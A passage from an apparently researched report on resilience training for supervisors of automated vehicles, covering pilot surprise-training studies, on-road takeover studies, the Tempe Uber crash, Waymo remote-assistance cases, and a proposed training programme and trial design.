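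NLR had earlier developed a similar technique with the Dutch airline KLM and tried it with 40 KLM pilots. Classroom teaching worked better when combined with coaching in a simulator, and the pilots became better at collecting information after an unexpected event. NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the technique to remain effective. Landman and colleagues point out that pilots in the trial were asked to concentrate on carrying out the technique, not on making the best decisions. The trial therefore shows that pilots can learn such a routine in a normal training slot, but gives little evidence that the routine makes them safer.

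### Letting a situation go wrong

Instructors disagree about whether trainees should cause the emergencies they practise. A pilot who deliberately flies through a stall alarm learns how a stall develops, but might also learn to ignore the alarm. *Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2022), a study for the FAA, compared the alternatives by testing 40 airline pilots.

During half an hour of practice, one group flew the aircraft into each stall and then recovered. For the other group, the simulator started from a paused scene at the moment the pilot had to act. In the two groups combined, stall recovery improved on nearly every measure. But both groups trained, so some of that improvement may have come from repeating the test in the same simulator.

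The researchers had expected the pilots who flew past alarms in training to respond to them more slowly later, but found no significant slowing. These pilots did feel more time pressure than the other group during an unexpected stall and an unexpected warning that they were close to the ground. Unexpected events may have seemed more abrupt to them because they had chosen when each stall began during training. They also tended to be better at telling real stalls from false ones. Landman and colleagues recommend combining stalls that pilots induce themselves, which teach recognition, with surprise stalls that demand a quick response.

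Pilots ask for more surprise in training. For *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures*, Cruit, Kochan and colleagues (2022) interviewed 50 US airline pilots with an average of 25 years' flying. The pilots said that when no procedure fitted an event, they adapted one they knew and relied on past experience and their knowledge of the aircraft's systems. They also described slowing down to think before acting, which they called "winding the clock". Most had received some training for unexpected events, but some said it lacked the element of surprise.

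The interviewees were very confident in their abilities and generally believed pilots handle unexpected events well. The researchers did not measure the interviewees' performance, and judged the interviews too weak a basis for recommending a particular form of training to test. The project's final report, *Human-in-the-Loop Method to Test the Effectiveness of Training Pilot Responses*, is a guide to running the experiments that would be needed.

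### How far drivers resemble pilots

Pilots, like drivers, sometimes have only seconds to act, so the usual objection to comparing them, that pilots have minutes, is only partly true. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* reports that in eight real take-offs that pilots abandoned, they took between 4.1 and 9.2 seconds to react, averaging 6.5 seconds. The average would use up most of an eight-second takeover warning. Boeing engineers who studied 69 abandoned take-offs found that the crew had misunderstood the cause in more than half of them, so pilots also misdiagnose problems under severe time pressure.

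But the benefits of surprise training have appeared mainly when pilots had time to plan. The varied group did better at landing an aircraft that had been failing for a minute or more, and the COOL group made better decisions after the first shock. A researcher who studied 40 two-pilot crews cited research to the Flight Safety Foundation showing that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels 917 metres in that time. If a startle affects drivers for that long, an urgent takeover will be over before they can think clearly again.

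A remote assistant is more like a pilot at high altitude. If the vehicle has stopped somewhere safe, she can take a breath, go through the camera images and consider more than one explanation without losing control of anything. COOL's main weakness in the experiment would matter much less to her, although she would still need to recognise exceptions, such as a vehicle stopped on a railway crossing.

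Airline pilots also work in pairs. One can fly while the other reads instruments, follows a checklist or questions a mistaken explanation. Some pilots who tried COOL suggested leaving the *observe* step to the pilot who was not flying. A driver has no trained partner, and any passenger may be asleep. However, Landman's experiments on varied practice and COOL tested pilots flying alone, so their results are less typical of airlines but more relevant to drivers.

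A bigger difference is that airline pilots repeat their training. A pilot who trains once a year is never much more than 12 months from the last session, while British drivers rarely train again after passing their test. If drivers face one novel takeover in ten years, as assumed earlier, a driver who practised for such events only when she qualified would wait ten years, on average, for the first one. The pilot experiments tested people soon after training, so they cannot show how much she would remember by then. NLR thought one session was not enough even for airline crews.

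Finally, airline pilots are professionals whom employers select, pay to train and can remove from duty. The pilots in the stall experiment had nearly 7,000 flying hours on average, yet when surprised they followed only one of the four recovery steps they had just practised. Private drivers would not necessarily do worse, because they brake and steer every day, whereas airline pilots almost never stall an aircraft. But private drivers have no employer to bring them back for practice, and most would have to pay for it themselves. Safety operators and remote operators do have an employer, so an airline's system of repeated training and checks would suit them much better than the owner of a Level 3 car.

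## Evidence from real roads: observed drives, crashes and remote operation

Researchers study how people serve as a backup for automation on real roads by riding with drivers on ordinary journeys. For more dangerous situations, they depend on crash investigations and on what companies are willing to disclose.

### Eight assessors in traffic jams

Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied eight people who train Dutch examiners to learn what an examiner should expect of someone who uses a Level 3 car. Each participant sat in the back of a Renault Espace, at a fake steering wheel and pedals. A partition hid the front seats and held a large screen with a live view of the road, and two small monitors replaced the door mirrors. In the front, a professional driver imitated an Automated Lane Keeping System in real traffic jams by staying in the lane and driving no faster than 60 km/h.

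The assessor pressed two buttons on the wheel to switch the automation on, and again to take over. An experimenter in the next seat controlled the takeover requests from a concealed keyboard. Roadworks, tunnels, motorcycles, oddly shaped vehicles or a gap of more than five seconds to the vehicle ahead could prompt a request. The experimenters also issued some requests at random.

The test drives averaged 73 minutes. In total, the assessors received 88 takeover requests, about one every seven minutes, and 34 of them were urgent. They also took over without a request 43 times. Some of these takeovers may have been for motorway exits, because the simulated system could only follow the main road.

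The assessors said aloud what they saw and thought. The researchers transcribed the recordings with software, corrected the transcripts and gave them to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google language model. They asked it for recurring themes in the "human requirements during transitions of control", and it produced five.

| Theme | Example from the drives |
| --- | --- |
| Checking the surroundings at once | One assessor wanted to know the free space and escape routes around the car before any request came |
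| Understanding the cause | Several looked for the reason for a request and could not find one |
| Stepping in to keep traffic flowing | Some took over because the car was slow or left large gaps that might annoy other drivers |
| Continuing to supervise | One said that "hands-off, brain-off" did not work for him |
| Knowing the mode and operating the controls | One pressed the buttons while the screen was still changing, and the system seemed not to react |

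Two of the themes partly reflect how the researchers ran the drives. Some requests were random, so an assessor who found no cause may have been right. The hidden driver also had to stay at or below 60 km/h even when the surrounding traffic was faster, and two experimenters let large gaps develop more often. This led to many of the voluntary takeovers. A real system with the same speed limit would annoy other drivers too, but another team could have recorded far fewer of these takeovers.

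The assessors also did not always check before they acted. One saw the red screen and automatically reached for the buttons, but admitted they had perhaps not been ready. If someone who trains examiners reacts this way to an urgent alarm, a routine like CHAT, which puts checking before taking over, may be hard to follow in urgent situations.

Using a language model to identify the themes is a smaller problem than it might appear, because a researcher checked its quotations against the recordings, and three other models given the same transcripts produced between four and eight themes that largely overlapped with the first set. However, models trained on similar text may miss the same things, and nobody compared their themes with ones that experienced researchers had drawn up independently. The instruction to look for "requirements" also made the model more likely to present what the assessors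 happened to do as something drivers need to do.

The set-up matters more. The assessors never steered, so the study doesn't show how well they would have driven after taking over. If one of them missed a lorry, the professional driver in front would still have seen it. The assessors had also read beforehand that they would be in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, so anyone who knew the term knew that a human was driving. They were experts and recognised that they were not typical. One attributed his alertness to his profession, and another expected ordinary drivers to check their mirrors less often.

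Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose using this expert behaviour as a standard for driving test candidates. Examiners would assess whether a candidate checks all round after a request, looks for its cause, takes over voluntarily when the car disrupts traffic, and confirms which mode the car is in. A Dutch driving test lasts about 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether someone stays attentive during a long automated drive, so they suggest addressing sustained attention mainly in training. They also argue that drivers should prove they can supervise actively before they are allowed to look away, much as pilots must master manual flight before they learn to manage advanced autopilots.

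These criteria are sensible for a first draft, but they reflect only what experts value. Nobody has yet tested whether drivers who meet them have fewer crashes. An examiner could also fail a candidate for reading a message while the system drives, which Level 3 systems are designed to allow.

### Other drives on public roads

Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite several earlier on-road studies. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) found that drivers responded faster on the road than in a simulator. Simulators may therefore overestimate takeover times, perhaps because a driver in a real car has more to lose by waiting. Dillmann and colleagues (2023) and Rydström and colleagues (2023) found that drivers' responses became faster over several rides, as they do in simulators.

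Rydström and colleagues studied non-critical takeovers. Most on-road experiments have the same limit, because ethics boards would not let a researcher place a stationary car in the path of a vehicle travelling at 110 km/h while its driver is reading. Road experiments therefore represent traffic and vehicles more realistically than simulator experiments do, but are less informative about emergencies.

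Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) found that drivers' visual attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving. With practice, a driver could become quicker at taking the wheel and still need this long to resume her usual way of looking. But the measure counts only attention to the road ahead, so a driver who spends several seconds checking her mirrors after a takeover request, as the Nottingham lesson teaches, would score as abnormal. So 15 seconds is not necessarily the time a driver needs before she is safe.

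Other on-road research that Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite treats a takeover as a sequence of actions. The sequence depends partly on where the driver is looking when the request comes and on how much her other activity occupies her hands. A single takeover time does not show these differences. Someone watching a film on the dashboard may need only to raise her eyes, whereas someone typing on a laptop also has to put the laptop aside.

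Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) observed mode confusion in cars with several automated modes. After a transition out of Level 3, drivers misunderstood what the system was doing. For example, a car might hand back control at the roadworks but continue to steer at Level 2. Because the wheel still moves by itself and the car stays in its lane, the driver may not realise that she now has to watch the road, even if she responded promptly to the takeover request. Simulator studies with only one automated mode cannot reproduce this problem.

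In a study by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2024), drivers new to Level 2 cars reported that, as they used the automation longer, they did more activities unrelated to driving and felt less uncomfortable about not monitoring it closely. These are self-reports, but they match the results from the week of simulated commutes.

### The Tempe crash

A safety operator's job is to resist this habit. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in detail how the company had prepared and supervised the operator.

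| Time before impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | The system detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 3.9 s | The car leaves a bend and enters a straight section of road |
| 1.2 s | The system determines that a collision is imminent and relies on the operator to act |
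| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 s | She begins to steer; the car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The system was designed to brake in an emergency only if it could avoid the collision altogether, not just reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

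The operator had to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands and one foot hovering over the controls, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. She had completed a three-week course covering company policy, vehicle handling and the system's limitations, with written and driving tests and a final week under a mentor. On a closed track, trainees practised with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians, including people crossing where they shouldn't. After training, she completed the test route 73 times in automated mode.

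She had therefore trained for almost exactly the event that occurred. She and other operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB found that her experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash. It named her visual distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing causes, and also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

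The evidence suggests that an attentive operator could have prevented the crash. From the start of the straight section, about 74 m before the point of impact, the pedestrian would have been in the operator's normal field of view. The NTSB calculated that hard braking within 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The 1.9-second limit seems cautious, because the calculation appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time available, although a braking car covers less ground than one that holds its speed. Stopping from 44 mph at the measured braking rate takes about 21 m, which leaves 53 m, or 2.7 seconds, to respond.

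The NTSB estimated overall that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. That is short, but the actual operator was supposed to have her hands and foot ready.

Complacency may not be the right word for what happened. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency, and cites research showing that people detect failures less well when a system rarely fails. But streaming a television show deliberately breaks the rules, whereas vigilance can lapse even in someone who is trying to watch. The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including an unbroken 26.5 seconds on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road that evening. Dozens of uneventful runs may have made looking away feel safe, and more practice with dummies would probably not have changed that.

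### An unwatched camera

Better supervision might have helped. The test car had a camera pointing at the operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Managers made infrequent spot-checks, usually after somebody had reported a possible violation. No colleague had reported her, and she had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

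Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car also carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop and would have been the person most likely to notice the driver's phone. Uber then simplified the recording with a tablet and gave the job to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now had more to do and had to look away from the road, though rarely, to use the tablet. In the NTSB's view, the second employee could also have spotted hazards, and their presence had reminded the driver of her responsibilities.

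When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. It installed a camera system that alerted the driver and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also expanded training on distraction, emergency manoeuvres and communication between the two operators. Uber made all these changes together, along with changes to its software and organisation, so it was impossible to tell from later results how much the training contributed.

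Nobody reviews private drivers' recordings, so an alert from the car is the closest thing most of them have to supervision. The NTSB found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes involving Level 2 cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it recommended that six manufacturers find more effective ways to detect and respond to a driver's lack of engagement.

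### A wrong answer about a school bus

In a more recent case, in January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the assistant wrongly answered no after another car had passed the bus. The robotaxi then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

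The assistant may have taken the passing car as a sign that the bus's signals were off, just as the drivers in the earlier example followed the cars ahead in taking the spilled paint for a lane marking. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing. But the situation was foreseeable, since Waymo had recalled its vehicles the month before, after Texas officials reported at least 19 cases that school year of its cars illegally passing school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

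Companies say that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. In one example from Waymo, a vehicle waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. This protection works when the sensors can detect the danger. An assistant's error is most dangerous when the system has little basis for rejecting it, as in Austin, where the system requested help because it was uncertain whether the signals were active.

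In a second case that month, in Santa Monica, California, a robotaxi travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a child, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency number and later directed the vehicle to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The assistant played no part in trying to avoid the collision but had to manage its aftermath, which requires different training from answering questions about road signs.

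### What companies told a senator

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) summarises the replies. The companies' letters, the first of which is from the driverless-lorry developer Aurora (2026), contain more detail on training, and four of them allow a rough comparison.

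| Company | Driving licence and experience | Training | Working time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | US licence, clean record, five years' driving history | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, assessment | 12-hour shifts with breaks |
| May Mobility | US licence, experience of remote operations | Course of several days, simulations, then supervised work with real vehicles | Shifts of 7 h 45 min, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
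| Motional | US licence, with a few exceptions for physical disability | About 60 days of classes, closed-course practice and supervised work | Not given |
| Tesla | US licence for at least three years | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases, assessment | About 7.5 hours of active work |

The differences in working time are large, given how badly people sustain attention. The companies don't say in any of these four letters whether trainees face situations that their course did not cover, or how often qualified assistants give wrong answers. They also wrote the letters for a critical senator, and nobody has independently checked the programmes they describe.

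Managers at May Mobility look for sessions that a remote assistant could have handled better, counsel the assistant, and turn the event into a training simulation so that other assistants can practice handling it. An airline can do something similar after an incident, but a private driver who nearly hits a barrier has no way to turn the experience into a lesson for other drivers.

The report criticises Waymo because half of its assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. The concern is reasonable because traffic rules, including those on school buses, differ between countries. But the assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was working in Novi, Michigan. Waymo's *Advice, not control* says that all its assistants must hold a driving licence. This requirement is worthwhile because a licence shows that someone once learned the local rules, but no driving test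 measures how well a person interprets an unfamiliar scene through cameras.

### Delays in the network and in the mind

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) referred to significant variations in response times when it announced the findings. The published figures are network delays, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant. Waymo gave 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility's delay was usually 100 to 140 milliseconds, and 500 at worst. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

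For remote assistance, these network delays are small compared with the time a person needs to think. Waymo told the senator that its vehicles receive advice "a matter of seconds" after asking, on average. At 30 mph, a vehicle travels 1.3 m during the extra 100 milliseconds on the overseas connection and 67 m during five seconds of looking and deciding. A vehicle already waiting behind a bus does not move during either delay, so the network delay itself probably had little to do with the mistake in Austin. Moving assistants closer to the vehicles would therefore address a smaller problem than helping them read a scene correctly.

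A remote driver has to keep correcting the steering from images that are already out of date. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. As a last resort, Tesla allows its remote operators to take over a stopped vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph. At that speed, the car moves 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds, enough to hit a cone or a pedestrian standing close by. Tesla's speed limits and connection checks reduce this risk, but outsiders cannot judge by how much without figures for its delays.

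### Numbers without a total

Every company refused to tell the senator how often its assistants intervene. May Mobility argued, with some merit, that companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead. Waymo said that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers, so a count of requests would exaggerate how much the vehicles depend on people. A company could avoid this problem by publishing separate counts of requests, answers, answers that the vehicle used, and answers that proved wrong.

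Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 per cent by 2026. Bloomfield and colleagues predict this kind of shift for safety operators, as engineers eliminate the familiar problems and leave people with the rest. If the number of other requests had stayed the same, requests about stationary obstacles would have fallen by more than 99 per cent. But other requests may also have increased, and without totals it is impossible to tell how much each changed.

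Uber's spot-checks have the same weakness, because the company kept records only of checks that found a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Nobody knows how many operators it checked. If it checked 36, half were breaking the rule, but if it checked 1,800 recordings of different shifts, only 1 per cent showed a violation.

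Successful recoveries are even less likely to leave a record. An operator who brakes for a pedestrian in Tempe, or an assistant who recognises a bus's signals, prevents the event that would have led to an investigation. Crash reports therefore cannot show what share of difficult situations people handle well. Studies of everyday driving help a little, because they record how often and why drivers of Level 2 cars take over without a crash. But a driver's choice to take over does not always mean the automation was about to fail.

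A long run without a crash is also weak evidence of good supervision. Seventy-three safe trips along a test route are statistically compatible with a crash risk as high as 4 per cent a trip, and that risk is for the car and operator combined. An operator who watches television will appear reliable until the car makes a mistake. The same problem applies to Waymo's claim of 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. Even if the figure is exactly right, it covers the whole service and does not show whether the remote assistants give good answers.

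Hindsight distorts judgments of the cases that do reach investigators. After the Tempe crash, a police officer driving along the road at 5 mph reported seeing a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the officer knew there was somebody to look for. Readers of the Austin bus case likewise know that the signals were active, which makes the assistant's mistake seem harder to understand than it may have been at the time.

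Companies could correct for this with recordings they already have. Waymo could mix the Austin images with ordinary requests, show them to assistants who do not know the case, and count how many give the same wrong answer. If many do, the problem is probably in the images, the question or the training, and dismissing one assistant would achieve little. To estimate the overall error rate, reviewers could check a random sample of answers without knowing what happened next. If they found no errors among 300, the true rate would probably be below 1 per cent.

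## What a resilience training programme for drivers would contain

A company could replay the Austin images to find out how common one mistake is, but its remote assistants also have to be ready for the next difficult case, which will probably not involve a school bus. Drivers also have to be ready for difficult cases unlike those they have seen before. The experiments with drivers and pilots suggest seven parts for a course that might help, but nobody has tested all seven together.

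| Part | What the trainee learns | Support so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits and responsibility | When the car may need her, with or without an alarm | Fair, for events the course describes |
| Takeover routine | To look and decide before steering, unless the car is already in danger | Fair for planned takeovers, none for emergencies |
| Hazard anticipation | To work out where a danger may be hidden | Good for test scores, mixed for crashes |
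| Varied, unannounced events | To adapt a principle to a new case | One small experiment with pilots |
| Practice under stress | To keep thinking when startled or rushed | Weak |
| Debriefing | To find out what she misread, and why | Weak, because experiments combine it with other training |
| Refreshers | To keep the skill between rare events | Plausible, but nobody knows the right interval |

### The evidence for each part

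Courses on driver assistance generally teach the system's limits, according to *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023). Lessons about the driver's responsibility may work better. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024) compared the two approaches in a driving simulator. Drivers benefited from the lesson on responsibility but not from the one on limits. The benefits were larger for events that the training had covered, which suggests that training may help less with events that no course covers.

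*Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing several parts at once. It divided 48 new drivers into three equal groups. One group learned only how to operate the car. Another also discussed real crashes, the system's limits and the driver's legal responsibilities. The third did all of this and then practised takeovers four times, with immediate feedback on speed and accuracy. In the test, each driver did sums or a memory task until the car gave six or ten seconds' warning of roadworks or fog.

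The group with the extra lessons took control 0.85 seconds sooner than the group without them, a difference of 28 metres at the road's 120 km/h limit. Practice did not make drivers take over any sooner, but those who had practised stayed closer to the centre of the lane than the untrained group. The trained drivers may have reacted sooner partly because they were already watching the road, which a Level 3 driver is not supposed to have to do. Before the warning, drivers with the extra lessons spent about 15 percentage points less of their time looking at the task screen than the untrained group, and those who had also practised spent about 23 points less. All the drivers also knew about the roadworks and the fog in advance.

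The takeover routine could be CHAT, the check-assess-take-over sequence from Nottingham, with an exception for emergencies.

Training in hazard anticipation has the most evidence, nearly all from ordinary cars. Hazard anticipation means working out where a danger could appear, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked lorry. A review summarised by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, found that in every study, young drivers improved at this after training. But none of the studies measured crashes, and the reviewers did not know how long the skill lasts.

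In *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016) tested whether training drivers to spot hazards reduces crashes. They recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 at Californian licensing offices, just after they passed their driving test. The offices alternated weekly between giving recruits a computer course with about eight minutes of training and giving them only a short test. Trained drivers spotted two of nine hidden hazards before the training and almost seven after it. Over the next 12 months, however, training had no significant overall effect on crashes. Trained men had 23.7 per cent fewer crashes than untrained men, while trained women had 10.7 per cent more than untrained women. The increase among women could easily be due to chance. Drivers' scores on the hazard test did not predict their crashes.

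The drivers had about nine crashes per 100 people that year, so even a trial of this size could reliably detect only a fall of about a quarter or more. It does not rule out a smaller benefit. A British trial, *Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024), offered hazard training to randomly chosen learners aged 17 to 24 and found no reduction in the collisions they reported in their first year of driving. Few of those offered the training used it, so the result is better evidence about offering voluntary courses than about the effect of completing the training.

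The effect of hazard training may also depend on what else drivers learn. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Safety in SAE Level-2 Vehicles* (2024) describes an experiment with 32 new drivers in four groups. Those who learned about both hazards and system limits were the most likely to act before a hazard developed. Those who learned only about hazards acted early less often than those who learned only how to operate the car. With eight people in each group, this could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test the whole programme as well as its parts.

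The main evidence for varied and unannounced events is the Delft experiment, in which pilots who had practised unpredictable failures were better at landing a damaged aircraft. Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025) reports that teenagers who practised more before driving alone had 30 per cent fewer crashes and near-crashes, and recommends practising in a variety of environments. But the teenagers were not randomly assigned to practise more, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

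The case for adding stress to the training is mostly theoretical. If stress narrows attention and makes people cling to a wrong frame, they should practise reframing under some stress. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, drivers who had practised showed a smaller rise in heart rate during takeovers than the untrained group, so practice may make a takeover less stressful. That doesn't show that adding stress to the practice would improve it further. A cautious instructor would begin with time pressure and save loud alarms for trainees who already have a routine to fall back on.

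The evidence for debriefing has a similar gap. Wang and colleagues gave feedback after every practice run, so nobody can say how much the feedback contributed. Ebnali and colleagues suggest refreshers in the car or at a driving school, because urgent takeovers are too rare for the response to become automatic, but they did not test refreshers.

### One session, from briefing to second surprise

Suppose the new owner of a Level 3 car has taken an online lesson at home and comes to a driving school for 90 minutes in a simulator.

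The instructor spends the first 15 minutes briefing the driver. He explains which tasks the car performs and which remain hers, then practises the takeover routine with her. If the car is leaving its lane or about to hit something, she should control it first and check the mirrors afterwards. He tells her that something unusual may happen during the course so that she can agree to it, but he does not say what or when. The briefing is meant to give her an accurate idea of her role and a response she can use without much thought.

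For the next 25 minutes, the car drives itself along a motorway at 110 km/h while she reads. It issues three takeover requests, each for an exit with a clear slip road. Each time, she leaves the motorway, rejoins it and goes back to her book. This stage teaches her little but creates a false sense of routine. By the third exit she probably expects a request to mean an easy exit, and she will need to overcome that expectation. The Warsaw drivers who waited for an alarm in the fog may have formed a similar expectation.

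The fourth request sounds the same, and she takes the wheel and prepares to take the exit. Then the lorry ahead moves over, revealing a queue of stationary cars eight seconds away, stretching back from the slip road into her lane. She has to give up the exit and either pass the queue or stop behind it. If she brakes hard, the driver behind sounds his horn. This event is meant to train her to drop a plan under some stress when it no longer fits, and to check the next lane before steering into it.

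In the 20-minute debrief, before showing the driver the recording, the instructor asks what she thought was happening, because the replay would alter her memory. They then look for the earliest clue, perhaps brake lights beyond the lorry, and count the seconds until she acted on it. He also asks what else could have produced the same clue. A driver who got past the queue by luck may not know that she made a mistake, like the Nottingham drivers who missed the tailgating car, so she needs the debrief as much as one who crashed. The debrief is meant to use one event to build a general habit of checking whether the facts still fit the plan.

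In the last event, which doesn't involve an exit, the car is travelling at 90 km/h with a lorry 40 metres behind. A contractor's van ahead has a 50 km/h road sign strapped to its back doors. The system mistakes the sign for the speed limit and brakes at 3 m/s² without a takeover request. If the lorry keeps its speed, it will reach the car in about 5.5 seconds. The driver has to look up, realise that nothing ahead calls for braking, and press the accelerator.

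She has a better chance here if she learned from the queue to compare what the car is doing with what she can see. A distrust of slip roads alone will not help her. The instructor ends by asking what the two events had in common. Handling the van well would show only that she could apply the lesson half an hour later. The school would also need many events and would have to keep changing them, because trainees talk to one another.

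### Three versions of the programme

Private drivers, safety operators and remote operators need different versions of the programme. No experiment has established how much training any of them needs, so the amounts below are judgements.

| | Private Level 3 driver | Safety operator | Remote operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before starting | One-hour online lesson and the 90-minute session | Four weeks, with at least six surprise sessions | Four weeks, mostly on recorded cases |
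| Equipment | Simulator with steering wheel and pedals | Simulator, and a test car on a closed track in which an instructor can trigger faults | The normal workstation, with real and altered camera images |
| Main emphasis | Getting from a book to a safe decision | Staying watchful and catching silent failures | Reading an unfamiliar scene, and saying when the images are not clear enough |
| Refreshers | A new session after three months, then every year | An unannounced fault on the track every month, and a full session every six months | A hidden test case every week, and a full session every three months |

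The version for private drivers is close to training that researchers have already delivered. The virtual-reality tour by Ebnali and colleagues took about half an hour and covered seven examples of taking over from the car and handing control back to it. The proposed session is as long but covers fewer events, two of them surprises.

The car could also provide brief reminders between sessions. The AAA Foundation, an American road safety charity, offered some drivers short interactive lessons at preset points along a 107-mile route in a study of partial automation. Such reminders could keep drivers' knowledge up to date, but could not safely expose them to surprises on a real motorway.

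Some of a safety operator's track sessions should contain no fault, so that she practises watching while nothing happens. A remote assistant can practise on recorded cases at her own desk, since they look much like real ones. A remote driver would also have to practise steering from delayed images and stopping the vehicle when the connection deteriorates.

Training private drivers would take far more equipment than training remote operators. A simulator that runs eight hours a day, 250 days a year, provides 2,000 hours of training. To give a million private drivers one 90-minute session a year, a country would need 750 simulators working at full capacity. A company with 500 remote operators could give each of them four two-hour sessions a year with two workstations.

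### A fair test

Thomas and colleagues ran a trial that is a good model because they compared everyone assigned to the training, including those who didn't finish it, with everyone who was not assigned to it. In the trained group, 122 people dropped out, and the dropouts who had taken the first test scored much lower on it than the people who stayed. If the researchers had excluded the dropouts, the remaining trainees might have seemed safer only because the weaker ones had left.

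To test the whole programme, researchers could build on the delayed test described earlier for driver courses. They would recruit owners of Level 3 cars and randomly assign them either to the programme or to the same amount of simulator time with ordinary takeovers and no surprises. Three to six months later, everyone would return for a drive without being told its purpose. After half an hour of uneventful automation, each driver would meet one of three novel events, chosen at random. The spilled paint could be one of them. People who had not seen the syllabus should design these events, since otherwise the instructors might train drivers for those particular events.

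The main outcome would be crash avoidance. A driver would fail if she hit something, left the road, or was hit by another vehicle after stopping in a live lane. Whoever scored the recordings should not know which group she was in. The researchers would also ask her what she thought was happening, but would analyse her answers separately.

If p₁ is the share of untrained drivers who fail and p₂ the share of trained drivers who fail, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

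n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is for a test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. To detect a fall in failures from 30 to 15 per cent, each group needs 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1275) / 0.0225 = 117.6, or about 120 people. If a quarter do not return after several months, the researchers would need to recruit 160 per group.

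| Failures without the programme | Failures with it | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 15% | about 120 |
| 30% | 20% | about 290 |
| 30% | 25% | about 1,250 |
| 5% | 2.5% | about 900 |

Halving the failures would be a very large effect, and a study sized to detect it could easily miss a smaller but still worthwhile one. The last row shows why the researchers should test the events on other drivers first. If an event is so easy that only one untrained driver in twenty fails, they will need far more people to show the same proportional benefit.

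Counting crashes on real roads is more practical for studying hazards that occur every day than for studying novel takeovers. If a driver meets one novel takeover in ten years, as assumed earlier, researchers would have to follow 1,200 drivers in each group for a year to observe 120 takeovers per group, and would need a way to learn of every one. The registry site Syfrah lists a trial on everyday hazards that began in July 2024, with a target of 8,000 participants. It will compare crash rates after training in hazard perception or in maintaining attention.

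That trial randomises whole locations instead of individuals. This can stop trainees from passing on what they learned to the comparison group, but people at the same location tend to be similar, so each adds less information. If 20 people attend each driving school and results within a school have a correlation of 0.02, the number of people needed per group rises from 120 to about 166, a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38.

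### Overconfidence, forgetting and blame

A driver who has handled two emergencies in a simulator may think she can handle anything, and so pay less attention on the road. Experience with automation seems to have a similar effect. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) found that drivers used to automation were almost twice as likely to do something distracting while it was on as when they drove manually. Drivers new to it were less likely to do so, though they tended to be somewhat drowsy.

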